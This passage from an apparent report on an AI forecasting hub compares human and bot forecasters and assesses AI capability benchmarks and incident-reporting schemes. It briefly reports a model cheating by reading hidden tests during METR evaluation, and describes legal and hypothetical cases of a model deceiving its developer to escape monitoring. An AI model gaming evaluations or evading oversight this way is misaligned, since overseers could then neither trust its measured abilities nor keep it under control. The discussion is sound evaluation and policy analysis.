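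According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the pooled forecast was about right on test scores, too low on revenue and too high on how prominent AI would become as a public issue. Forecasters therefore do not always underestimate AI, and raising every answer to correct for the errors of 2022 would have made some good forecasts worse.

This group may have done better on test scores for several reasons. It forecast one year ahead instead of two or three, and 275 of its members answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which gave them new evidence of what AI systems could do. The participants also chose to take part, and they expected AI to advance quickly, with a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task.

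LEAP's experts gave 2050 for a milestone that is arguably easier. So two pools of people who know a lot about AI differ by about twenty years, far more than the difference between using a mean and using a median. We can't tell from the 2025 results which pool is right, because participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same over the year as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, there was likewise almost no link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

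Three of the AI Futures Project's staff did very well individually, coming 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 participants. They did especially well on Cybench, a test of hacking skills on which AI systems improved faster than the pooled forecast predicted. Lucky optimism does not fully explain their results, because each made his worst forecast, relative to the other participants, on a test where he had expected faster progress than occurred.

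These ranks are harder to interpret because people submitted their forecasts on different dates. Those who answered after o3 had an advantage over those who answered before it, so the AI Futures Project also ranked the two groups separately. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st overall but eighth among the 138 who answered before o3. A hub with a common deadline would not need separate rankings.

### What Metaculus's record covers

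Metaculus has pooled forecasts for much longer. Its community prediction is the median of its users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. This median has ranked in the top ten on the site over every two-year period since 2016, so very few individuals have consistently beaten it.

Metaculus measures forecasters' relative accuracy with a peer score, which compares the probability a forecaster gave the actual outcome with the probabilities everyone else gave it. A forecaster of average accuracy scores zero. According to Metaculus, the community prediction averages 14.8. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to giving the right answer about 1.16 times the probability that other forecasters typically gave it.

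That figure covers every subject on the site, including elections and sport, so it can't show how well the community forecasts AI. Evidence from other forecasting platforms can't show this either. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Stated probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the areas with the most serious consequences, so forecasts can be well calibrated overall and still be poorly calibrated on the few questions that matter most.

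Even questions about AI can have little to do with AI risk. Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament included questions on whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March and whether the US government would list Anthropic as a supply chain risk on May 1. Someone could answer both well by following business and political news, without any idea what the next models could do.

### Have AI forecasters caught up with people?

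A hub can now pool forecasts from AI systems instead of relying on people. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI forecasters with superforecasters on two types of general question. It generates "dataset" questions automatically from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. It takes "market" questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets, including Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket.

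In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it, then combines forecasts from several models. Another language model reviews their reasoning before the system gives its final answer.

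"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute calculated a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The test found no sign of a real difference, but it could easily miss a small one.

The human scores in this comparison are also out of date. The superforecasters last answered ForecastBench's questions in 2024, and the AI systems have since answered different ones. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

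Good Judgment has been the most persistent critic, and it has a stake in the result because it sells superforecasters' estimates. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes LEAP panellists who objected that the questions favour machines that can look up a lot of data, and that testing many systems every two weeks will eventually turn up one that passes by luck. Its *Not So Fast* adds that some market questions are really data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and that AI systems may simply be copying market prices.

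These are reasonable criticisms, but Metaculus's tournaments answer the most important one. They give current AI systems and current professional forecasters the same questions, and hide the professionals' answers from the AI systems. The gap between the two groups almost closed in 2026, so it is now hard to argue that good human forecasters have a clear advantage on general questions about the next few months.

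*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems also held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and bots, in August 2026. De Neufville works with one of the companies that build these systems. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

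In a LEAP wave published in February 2026, superforecasters' median date for AI to beat ForecastBench's human benchmark was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. AI has reached parity with the benchmark but has not yet clearly beaten it, so the question remains open. Even so, the superforecasters' date now looks too late.

Alexander sees a remaining challenge in conditional questions, such as how a party's election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Governments would also want conditional forecasts about AI, such as whether a proposed law would reduce incidents. A system's success on ordinary questions, such as whether a party will win an election, is only weak evidence that it can produce conditional forecasts.

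### Why ten bots did better than 274

Metaculus's tournaments also show what happens when a pool accepts almost everyone. Its main measure is a head-to-head score, which compares the probability that each team gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}\right)$$

The Pros are ten people whom Metaculus chose for their forecasting records and clear explanations. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave 60% to an event that happened and the bots gave 53%, the bots would score about −12. Because the score uses a logarithm, confident mistakes lower it sharply. If the Pros gave 10% to an event that happened and the bots gave 1%, the bots would score −230.

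| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

By the summer of 2026, a team of the ten best bots had almost matched the Pros. Its score relative to them was −0.26, a gap well within the range of chance (p = 0.935). When Metaculus pooled all 274 bots, the score was −12.08 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). On a yes-or-no question, a score of −0.26 corresponds to putting about 0.3% less probability on the right answer than the Pros did, and −12.08 to about 11% less.

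Metaculus had found a similar pattern in the spring, when it tested teams of many sizes. The best bot alone scored −4.51. Teams of two to ten scored around −2, with no clear difference between them. As in the disease hubs, the first few members provided nearly all the benefit, but here accuracy fell as teams grew beyond ten members and levelled off at around fifty.

The error formula predicts no harm because it assumes that all forecasters are equally good, but in an open bot tournament most are weaker than the best few. Metaculus pools yes-or-no forecasts by taking the median, so a mediocre majority can determine the result. If ten good bots forecast 80% and most of the other 264 forecast between 50% and 70%, the median will also be between 50% and 70%.

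Many of the bots were also very similar. Metaculus itself ran more than 60 of the 173 bots in the spring tournament, nearly all with the same prompt but different language models. The prompt advises giving extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for general questions, and about two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions that spring resolved as "no". But on questions about AI progress, it could lead dozens of bots to repeat the mistake of 2022.

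Pooling seems to have helped the best bots more than it helped the Pros. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, yet the two teams' scores were nearly equal. In the summer, four Pros beat every bot. The Pros could read and discuss each other's forecasts, which may have made their errors more alike and so reduced the benefit of pooling. If so, a hub should collect forecasts before its members talk to each other.

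The way Metaculus chose its ten bots matters as much as the number it chose. In the spring it ranked bots on 198 scored questions that the Pros had not answered, then tested the top ten as a team on 99 others. If it had picked the ten that did best on those same 99 questions, it would have rewarded luck and made the bots look better than they were. A hub should likewise screen its members on one set of questions and judge the pool on another.

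Screening out weak forecasters is easier than finding the right weight for each one, which often failed with COVID-19 models. Metaculus could not reliably tell its ten best bots apart, but it only had to separate them from the much weaker ones and then weight them equally. A hub could still let anyone submit forecasts and publish them all, but include only forecasters with a good enough record in its official pool.

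That record is hard to get for AI risk. Metaculus scored its bots on nearly 200 screening questions in about four months, whereas the 2022 tournament had 38 resolved questions after almost three years, and only some were about AI. Screening on general questions would be quicker, but superforecasters already have unusually good records on such questions, and in 2022 they gave the four AI results less than half the probability that domain experts did.

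## Which AI outcomes could forecasts be scored against?

A hub could already score forecasts of AI test results, as long as it sets the rules of each test in advance and is ready to replace a test at short notice. It could also score forecasts of how many AI incidents a public database will record, but that number is much harder to interpret because it can rise while AI systems are becoming safer. Reports that companies must send to governments would be better evidence, but the public will see very little of them.

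Weekly COVID-19 deaths were a convenient target. The US hub could define them in a sentence, and Johns Hopkins University updated its count daily and had nothing to gain from any particular forecast. An AI target likewise needs a definition published before the forecasting deadline, frequent measurements, and someone independent to make them. The US hub got a new death count for each of 55 locations every week, whereas a quarterly measure of the best AI model produces only four outcomes a year. With so few outcomes, an AI hub would need several targets, and even then it would take years to distinguish good forecasters from lucky ones.

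### METR's time horizons

Researchers at METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

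$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person takes to do the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon (the value of *t* at which its probability of success is one half), and β controls how fast that probability falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours.

The horizon measures task difficulty, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for eight hours. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every eight-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

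METR is a nonprofit separate from the AI companies, although it depends on them for access to some models. Its irregular publication schedule would be awkward for a hub. In the first five months of 2026, it added results on six dates, none in March. It skips some model releases, and an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. A question about "the longest time horizon of any model" might therefore have no answer on the due date. A question about "the longest time horizon that METR has published by June 30" would always have one, but forecasters would also have to guess which models METR will have tested by then.

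The error bars are a more serious problem. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If one team had forecast 8 hours and another 20, the first would be closer to the published estimate, but the second would be closer to the true figure if that were 25 hours. A hub can still score both teams against the published estimate, but the ranking would depend heavily on measurement error.

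METR also revises its estimates. In January 2026, it moved to a larger set of tasks, which changed the horizons of models it had already tested (METR, 2026). In March, it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting (METR, 2026). It also tested the effect of using other curves and of leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public (METR, 2026). In November, a pseudonymous blog post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), reanalysed the human times, including the failed attempts that METR leaves out.

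| Change to the method | Effect on 50% time horizons |
|---|---|
| Larger set of tasks | Two versions of GPT-4 down 35% and 57%; GPT-5 up 55%; Claude Opus 4.5 up 11% |
| Corrected mistake | Recent models down by up to 20% |
| Different curve | Recent models down by up to 35% |
| No public tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 down 40%; most others similar |
| Allowing for people's failed attempts | Up 28% to 47% |

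A forecast of ten hours could therefore be exactly right one day and 25% too high the next, even if no AI model had changed. The hub has to say in advance which version of the number it will score forecasts against.

Forecasters could instead predict the doubling time of the horizons, which is less sensitive to errors in the human times than to a change of tasks. ErnestScribbler found that it moved by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. When METR changed its tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by about 21%, from 165 days to 131. METR has to keep adding tasks, so the estimate could shift again.

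METR has to expand its task set because AI models keep reaching the limit of the existing tasks. It released a larger set on January 29, 2026. On May 8, little more than three months later, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had just reached "at least 16 hours", and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long.

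Saturation can make a good forecast impossible to score. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a record time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. In March she wrote that these figures already seemed much too conservative. Most of her range lay above 16 hours, where METR's tasks could no longer distinguish one horizon from another, so collecting the hub's usual 23 quantiles would have been useless.

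METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one new task, AI systems had to design a test of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the resulting tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks measure something important that automatic marking misses, but their outcomes depend on the judges, so a hub would need to know who the judges were and how often they agreed.

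Evaluators must also decide how to score cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to read hidden tests and expected answers during its evaluation. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same standard tools, and warned that the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how it treated those attempts. A target definition should therefore state whether a run that involved cheating counts as a failure, or accept METR's main published estimate.

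### Does a longer horizon mean more useful work?

A precise target can still mislead people who read the forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their companies. He estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours from benchmarks for September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

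The gap is probably smaller than those ratios suggest. Naam converted the 26.7-hour figure from a different index, so it isn't a METR measurement. METR also times people who are new to a task, and someone who knew the project would finish sooner. But neither point comes close to explaining a factor of more than a hundred. The internal work is also messier, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. A hub that forecasts time horizons should describe them as results on a set of software tasks, never as "AI can do a day's work".

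The uneven units of time horizons are also a problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has evenly spaced units.

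This matters for WIS, which adds up errors in the units of the target. An error of two hours is large when the record is one hour and small when it is forty. Scoring the logarithm of the horizon would make more sense, because it would treat forecasts of half the outcome and double the outcome as equally wrong. Fithian's result shows that even equal ratios don't represent equal progress, so a hub shouldn't use the scores to claim that forecasters predicted one period of AI progress better than another.

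### Epoch AI's capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids relying on any one test. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale, using models that have taken several of them to work out which benchmarks are harder. The method comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. In simplified form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

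$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all of these together from the available results, and *C* is the model's ECI.

The formula also shows why single benchmarks stop being useful as models improve. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and *a* equal to 0.1, a model at 150 should score 50% and one at 160 should score 73%. But a model at 190 should score 98% and one at 200 should score 99%. At that level, ten more points of capability barely change the score, and a few faulty questions could hide the difference. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The index can continue after that, as long as Epoch AI keeps adding harder benchmarks and enough models take both old and new ones.

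Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* defines the index's arbitrary scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and a medium-effort version of GPT-5 at 150, and describes keeping those values as a rough plan. Epoch AI updates the index periodically, so an old model's score can change when new results arrive.

Traders already forecast the ECI in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, which is decided by the highest score Epoch AI has reported by December 31, 2026. In one snapshot, they gave a 29% chance to a score between 170 and 175 and a 7% chance to 185 or more. If Epoch AI changes its method, the latest official scores count. If the meaning of the scores changes, the person resolving the question may adjust them "as deemed appropriate" or declare the outcome ambiguous. These rules are more careful than those of most forecasting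 questions, but they let one person settle the most likely dispute after the forecasts are in.

The index shares the time horizon's main weakness, which is that it consists of tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real work tasks from its own staff. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

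### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure that is closer to paid work. It tests AI systems on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, such as designing products and editing video. Human reviewers compare the AI system's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI system's work at least as good. In October 2025 the best system scored 2.5%, or six projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the score of either Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

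With 240 projects, a score of 41% has a sampling margin of error of about six percentage points either way. That is small compared with the rise of nearly 39 points in thirteen months, so a hub could score annual forecasts without much worry about noise. Quarterly forecasts would be harder to judge if progress slowed.

The score also has more room left to rise than scores on many tests, although another year at the past year's pace could use up that room. Human review takes time, and results have no fixed schedule. Anthropic published the latest record itself, so the hub would have to specify in the target whether a developer's figure counts before the index's organisers confirm it.

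### How ARC-AGI-3 was nearly used up in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out how to succeed in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

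That score came from a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports a score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup, so which model ranks first depends on the setup used.

| Result in November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard setup | 70.3% | 79% |
| Setup adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% | Not applicable |

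Suppose a forecaster had given a 90% chance that some model would score at least 90% by the end of November. If adapted setups count, the event happened and the forecast gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01. If only the standard setup counts, the event didn't happen and the forecast gets a terrible score of 0.81. Either rule is defensible, because the standard setup is fairer for comparing models, while an adapted one may better show what a determined user can get out of a model. A hub could make them two separate targets, but it must not choose between them after seeing the results.

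The speed of progress is just as difficult to handle. Under the looser rule, the test went from almost no successes to a perfect score in eight months, so a question about the next quarter's record would be pointless. A hub should therefore set a retirement rule when it adopts a test. For example, it could start collecting forecasts on a successor once the best score passes 60%, and drop the old test at 90%. Even that might be too slow, since a single model release can push the best score past both thresholds.

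A held-out benchmark, whose questions AI developers can't see or train on, saturates later than a public one, but it still saturates. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell when the public tasks were excluded, which shows why keeping questions secret matters. However, METR attributes the fall to high scores on one particular group of tasks, and most models did about equally well with or without the public tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends held-out tests, monthly batches of new questions, and evaluators based outside the AI companies.

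Monthly questions would suit a hub's rounds well. But a new batch may be easier or harder than the last, so a five-point rise in scores could come from the questions rather than the models. To tell which, the organisers would have to repeat some secret questions in each batch or give the new questions to several older models. Outsiders also can't check a secret test for mistakes, so a second organisation should have access to the questions.

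### Which capability measures meet the standard?

| Measure | Who runs it | How often | Main uncertainty | Room to rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | METR, a nonprofit | Irregular, with some models left out | Often a factor of two either way, and more near the limit | Little above 16 hours on the early 2026 tasks |
| ECI | Epoch AI, a research group | Periodic | Changes in benchmarks and scale | No fixed ceiling, if Epoch AI adds harder tests |
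| Remote Labor Index | Its research team, though developers also publish scores | No fixed schedule | About six points either way at a score of 41% | 59 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize Foundation | When it verifies new models | Standard or adapted setup | 21 points on the standard setup |

None of these is as good a target as weekly deaths. The ECI is the best main capability target for a hub because it can outlast any single test, and the problem of its shifting scale is easy to fix. The Remote Labor Index would be a useful second target, since it measures finished work. METR's horizons are valuable evidence for forecasters, but in 2026 the error bars for the leading models were too wide for fair scoring.

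### What counts as an AI incident?

Incident counts are closer to what governments care about but much harder to define. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI with nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers can usually specify in advance how a system might fail. General-purpose AI systems can fail in too many ways to list, so databases and laws mostly define incidents by the harm that follows.

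The AI Incident Database, online since 2020, defines an incident broadly, as alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Anyone can submit a news article or other public report. Editors decide whether to accept it, and group reports of the same event under one number. Because the harm only has to be alleged, editors can record an event without proving what caused it. This makes the database timely, but some entries may be wrong.

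The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches the world's news. It separates incidents, in which an AI system led to harm, from hazards, in which one plausibly could have. Automation lets the monitor cover more news than volunteers could. But a change in its software or its list of news outlets could change the count even if nothing had changed in the world.

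Laws use narrower definitions and give companies deadlines. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports.

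California's SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk. It covers catastrophic harm, as well as deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows SB 53.

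| Scheme | Deadline | What the public sees | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | None | Each incident and the reports about it | Running |
| OECD monitor | None | Each event and news articles about it | Running |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No requirement to publish individual reports | Duties for these systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
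| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No requirement to publish individual reports | In use |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | A yearly summary without names, from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | A yearly report | Takes effect in January 2027 |

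*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports the EU postponement. Because of the delay, what might have become the largest official source of incident counts will not be available until at least the end of 2027.

Two imaginary cases show how little these schemes overlap. In the first, a chatbot's advice contributes to a user's death and newspapers report it. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor would probably both record the death. If the EU code covered the model, and a link between the model and the death was reasonably likely, the developer would have ten days to report it. SB 53 probably wouldn't apply, because a single death from bad advice involves neither stolen weights nor a loss of control, and is far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

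In the second case, a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring during ordinary work, and nobody is hurt. California might require a report within 15 days. The EU probably wouldn't, since no harm followed, and the case could appear in the two public databases only if someone disclosed it. Nobody can score a forecast of "the number of serious AI incidents" unless it names a scheme.

The legal reports should eventually be more complete than newspaper stories, because companies can see events that no journalist hears about. But a yearly summary gives a hub only one outcome a year, and SB 53 doesn't guarantee that the summary will include a usable count. The state could easily fix both problems by publishing quarterly counts of reports in each of the law's four categories. It would not need to name a company or describe an event, although very small numbers might still let people guess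 who was involved.

### Why reports can triple when the risk is unchanged

Even a clear definition leaves the question of what a count measures. The number of reports is the product of three things:

$$\text{reports} = \text{uses} \times \text{incidents per use} \times \text{share of incidents reported}$$

The last term includes detection, because people can only report incidents they notice. Suppose that use of AI doubles and the share of incidents reported rises by half, perhaps because journalists take more interest.

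| | First year | Second year, same risk per use | Second year, half the risk per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 million | 200 million | 200 million |
| Incidents per million uses | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Actual incidents | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Share reported | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Reports | 100 | 300 | 150 |

In the middle column, reports triple even though each use is as risky as before. In the last column, each use is half as risky, but reports still rise by 50%. Total harm also matters, and it doubles in the middle column, which is much less than the increase in reports.

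The number of reported incidents could also fall while the harm continued, if companies had to report less or editors ran out of time. Counts of American COVID-19 hospital admissions had the same weakness once hospital reporting became voluntary, but the CDC published how many hospitals were reporting. An incident database could likewise publish how many submissions it received, how many it rejected and how many were waiting for an editor.

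A measure of use would help most, because dividing incidents by the number of users or hours of use would give something closer to a rate. AI companies hold the best data on use but publish it selectively, so outsiders would have to rely on surveys. Surveys can count users reasonably well, but they miss much of the work that AI agents do without a person watching.

Another partial remedy is to forecast the most severe incidents separately. News outlets are more likely to cover a death than a rude chatbot, so the share of deaths that gets reported probably changes less from year to year. But there are far fewer deaths to count, and the worst catastrophes have no count at all, so they are a separate problem.

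### How noisy would an incident count be?

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* reports 233 incidents in 2024 from the AI Incident Database, 56% more than in 2023 and an average of about 58 a quarter. If incidents happened independently at a steady rate, most quarterly counts would fall between about 43 and 73 by chance alone. Two successive quarters would have to differ by about 21 incidents, more than a third of the quarterly average, to suggest that the rate had changed.

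Real counts would vary even more, because incidents come in clusters. A new image generator can lead to dozens of similar complaints in a month, and editors must decide whether these are one incident or many. A hub's forecasts should therefore have wide intervals.

Nobody seems to have published a series of scored forecasts of AI incident counts comparable to those for flu or even for AI tests. Nobody yet knows whether a pool of forecasters would beat a simple baseline. Finding out would be inexpensive, since the AI Incident Database is public and a year of quarterly forecasting rounds would give a first indication.

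### Late reports and nowcasts

An incident may enter a database weeks or years after it happened, for example because a victim went to court first or a journalist took time to uncover it. The count for the latest quarter will therefore nearly always be too low, and a reader who doesn't know about the delay could mistake the missing reports for a decline in incidents.

A nowcast corrects for this by using past delays. Suppose the database contains 30 incidents for a quarter on the day after it ends. If editors had usually entered 60% of a quarter's eventual total by that point, a simple estimate of the total is

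$$\frac{30}{0.60} = 50$$

The share will vary. If it has ranged from 50% to 75%, the nowcast should range from 40 to 60. A team can update its estimate each week as more reports arrive.

This works only while delays stay fairly stable. Suppose the editors start using an AI tool that helps them enter 80% of incidents by the end of the quarter. The true total would then be about 38, but the old method would still give 50. The hub should publish both the date each incident happened and the date it entered the database, so that teams can spot such a change. Epidemiologists need the same two dates to nowcast when hospital reports arrive late.

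Nowcasts are a sensible starting point for an incident hub. Teams would find out within months how accurate their nowcasts were, officials would get a better estimate of the recent past, and everyone would learn the patterns in reporting delays before trying to forecast a year ahead.

### Two targets written out in full

The definitions below use the ECI and the AI Incident Database, so the hub can score forecasts without asking an AI company for data. For each definition, forecasters submit the same 23 quantiles as in the COVID-19 hub, and the hub scores them against a version of the data from a fixed day.

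The capability target first needs a way to deal with changes in the ECI's scale. Let *B* be the best model's score, *S* the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and *G* the score of GPT-5 (medium), all from the same table. The rescaled score is

$$130 + 20 \times \frac{B - S}{G - S}$$

If the three scores are 172, 130 and 150, the result is 172. If Epoch AI later halved every number, they would be 86, 65 and 75, and the result would still be 172. The formula cancels any change that only shifts or stretches the whole scale. A new set of benchmarks could still change the relative gaps between the models' scores, so the revision rule has to cover that case.

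| Capability target | Rule |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The highest rescaled ECI of any model that members of the public could use, free or for payment, on June 30, 2027 |
| Source | Epoch AI's public table of ECI scores |
| Forecasts due | March 31, 2027, at 11pm UTC |
| Scoring date | The table as it stands at noon UTC on August 16, 2027 |
| Revision rule | The hub saves that table and ignores later changes. Changes to benchmarks or methods before that date count, after rescaling. |
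| Fallback | If the table is missing or lacks either reference model, the hub uses the last complete table that Epoch AI published after June 30. If there is none, it cancels the question and scores nobody. |

The gap of nearly seven weeks gives Epoch AI time to test models released in late June. If it hasn't tested a model by then, that model doesn't count. This rule will occasionally produce an outcome that is too low, but it means nobody at the hub has to estimate a missing score. The baseline should extend a straight line through the record scores of the previous two years.

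| Incident target | Rule |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The number of separate incidents that the AI Incident Database dates between April 1 and June 30, 2027 |
| Source | The database's downloadable public snapshots |
| Forecasts due | March 31, 2027, at 11pm UTC; weekly nowcasts from July 1 to September 30 |
| Scoring date | The first snapshot after September 30, 2027 |
| Revision rule | The hub counts incidents as that snapshot lists them, and ignores later additions, mergers and deletions. It publishes an updated count a year later but doesn't change the scores. |
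| Fallback | If there is no snapshot by October 31, the hub counts the incidents on the database's website that day. If the editors have changed their definition of an incident since March 31, or added nothing for four weeks in a row, it cancels the question and scores nobody. |

The baseline for this target should be the count for October to December 2026 as it stood on March 31, 2027, so that both counts have had three months for late reports to arrive. Using the January to March figure would make the baseline artificially low, since many of that quarter's incidents would still be missing.

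The hub should label the forecast "incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database" and publish it with the number of submissions the editors received. If the count rose from 60 to 90, readers could then check whether submissions had risen too.

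## What can be done about rare or distant harms?

A hub could not learn soon enough to be useful whether a catastrophe has a 1% or a 0.1% chance of happening each year. It could still project what would happen under different policies, as American modellers did for COVID-19 vaccines, and score forecasts of the smaller steps that might lead to a catastrophe. Neither method would produce a tested probability of the catastrophe itself.

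The disease hubs usually forecast one to four weeks ahead, as Kerr and colleagues note, so inaccurate models soon had poor track records. But a forecaster who predicts a catastrophe by 2060 may retire before anyone can score the forecast.

### How much evidence would it take?

Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 1% a year. Alice says 1% and Bob says 0.1%. A year without a disaster raises the odds that Bob is the better forecaster by less than 1%, because he gave that outcome a 99.9% chance and Alice gave it 99%. If a disaster happens, the odds move tenfold in Alice's favour, because she gave it ten times the probability that Bob did.

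The average evidence from one question is the average logarithm of these ratios, in units called nats:

$$0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.001} + 0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999} \approx 0.014$$

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3 nats. If each question provides 0.014 nats, reaching those odds takes about 213 independent questions, or 213 years for a hub that asks one question a year. The US COVID-19 hub collected that many death counts in four weeks, although they were far from independent.

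Even 213 questions might not be enough, because the result depends on how many disasters happen to occur.

| Disasters in 213 questions | Chance of this | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 7 to 1 for Bob, who is wrong |
| One | 25% | 1.5 to 1 for Alice |
| Two | 27% | 15 to 1 for Alice |
| Three or more | 36% | At least 149 to 1 for Alice |

Asking about ten unrelated kinds of disaster each year would cut the wait to about 21 years. But AI disasters would probably be related, since one widely used model could cause several of them.

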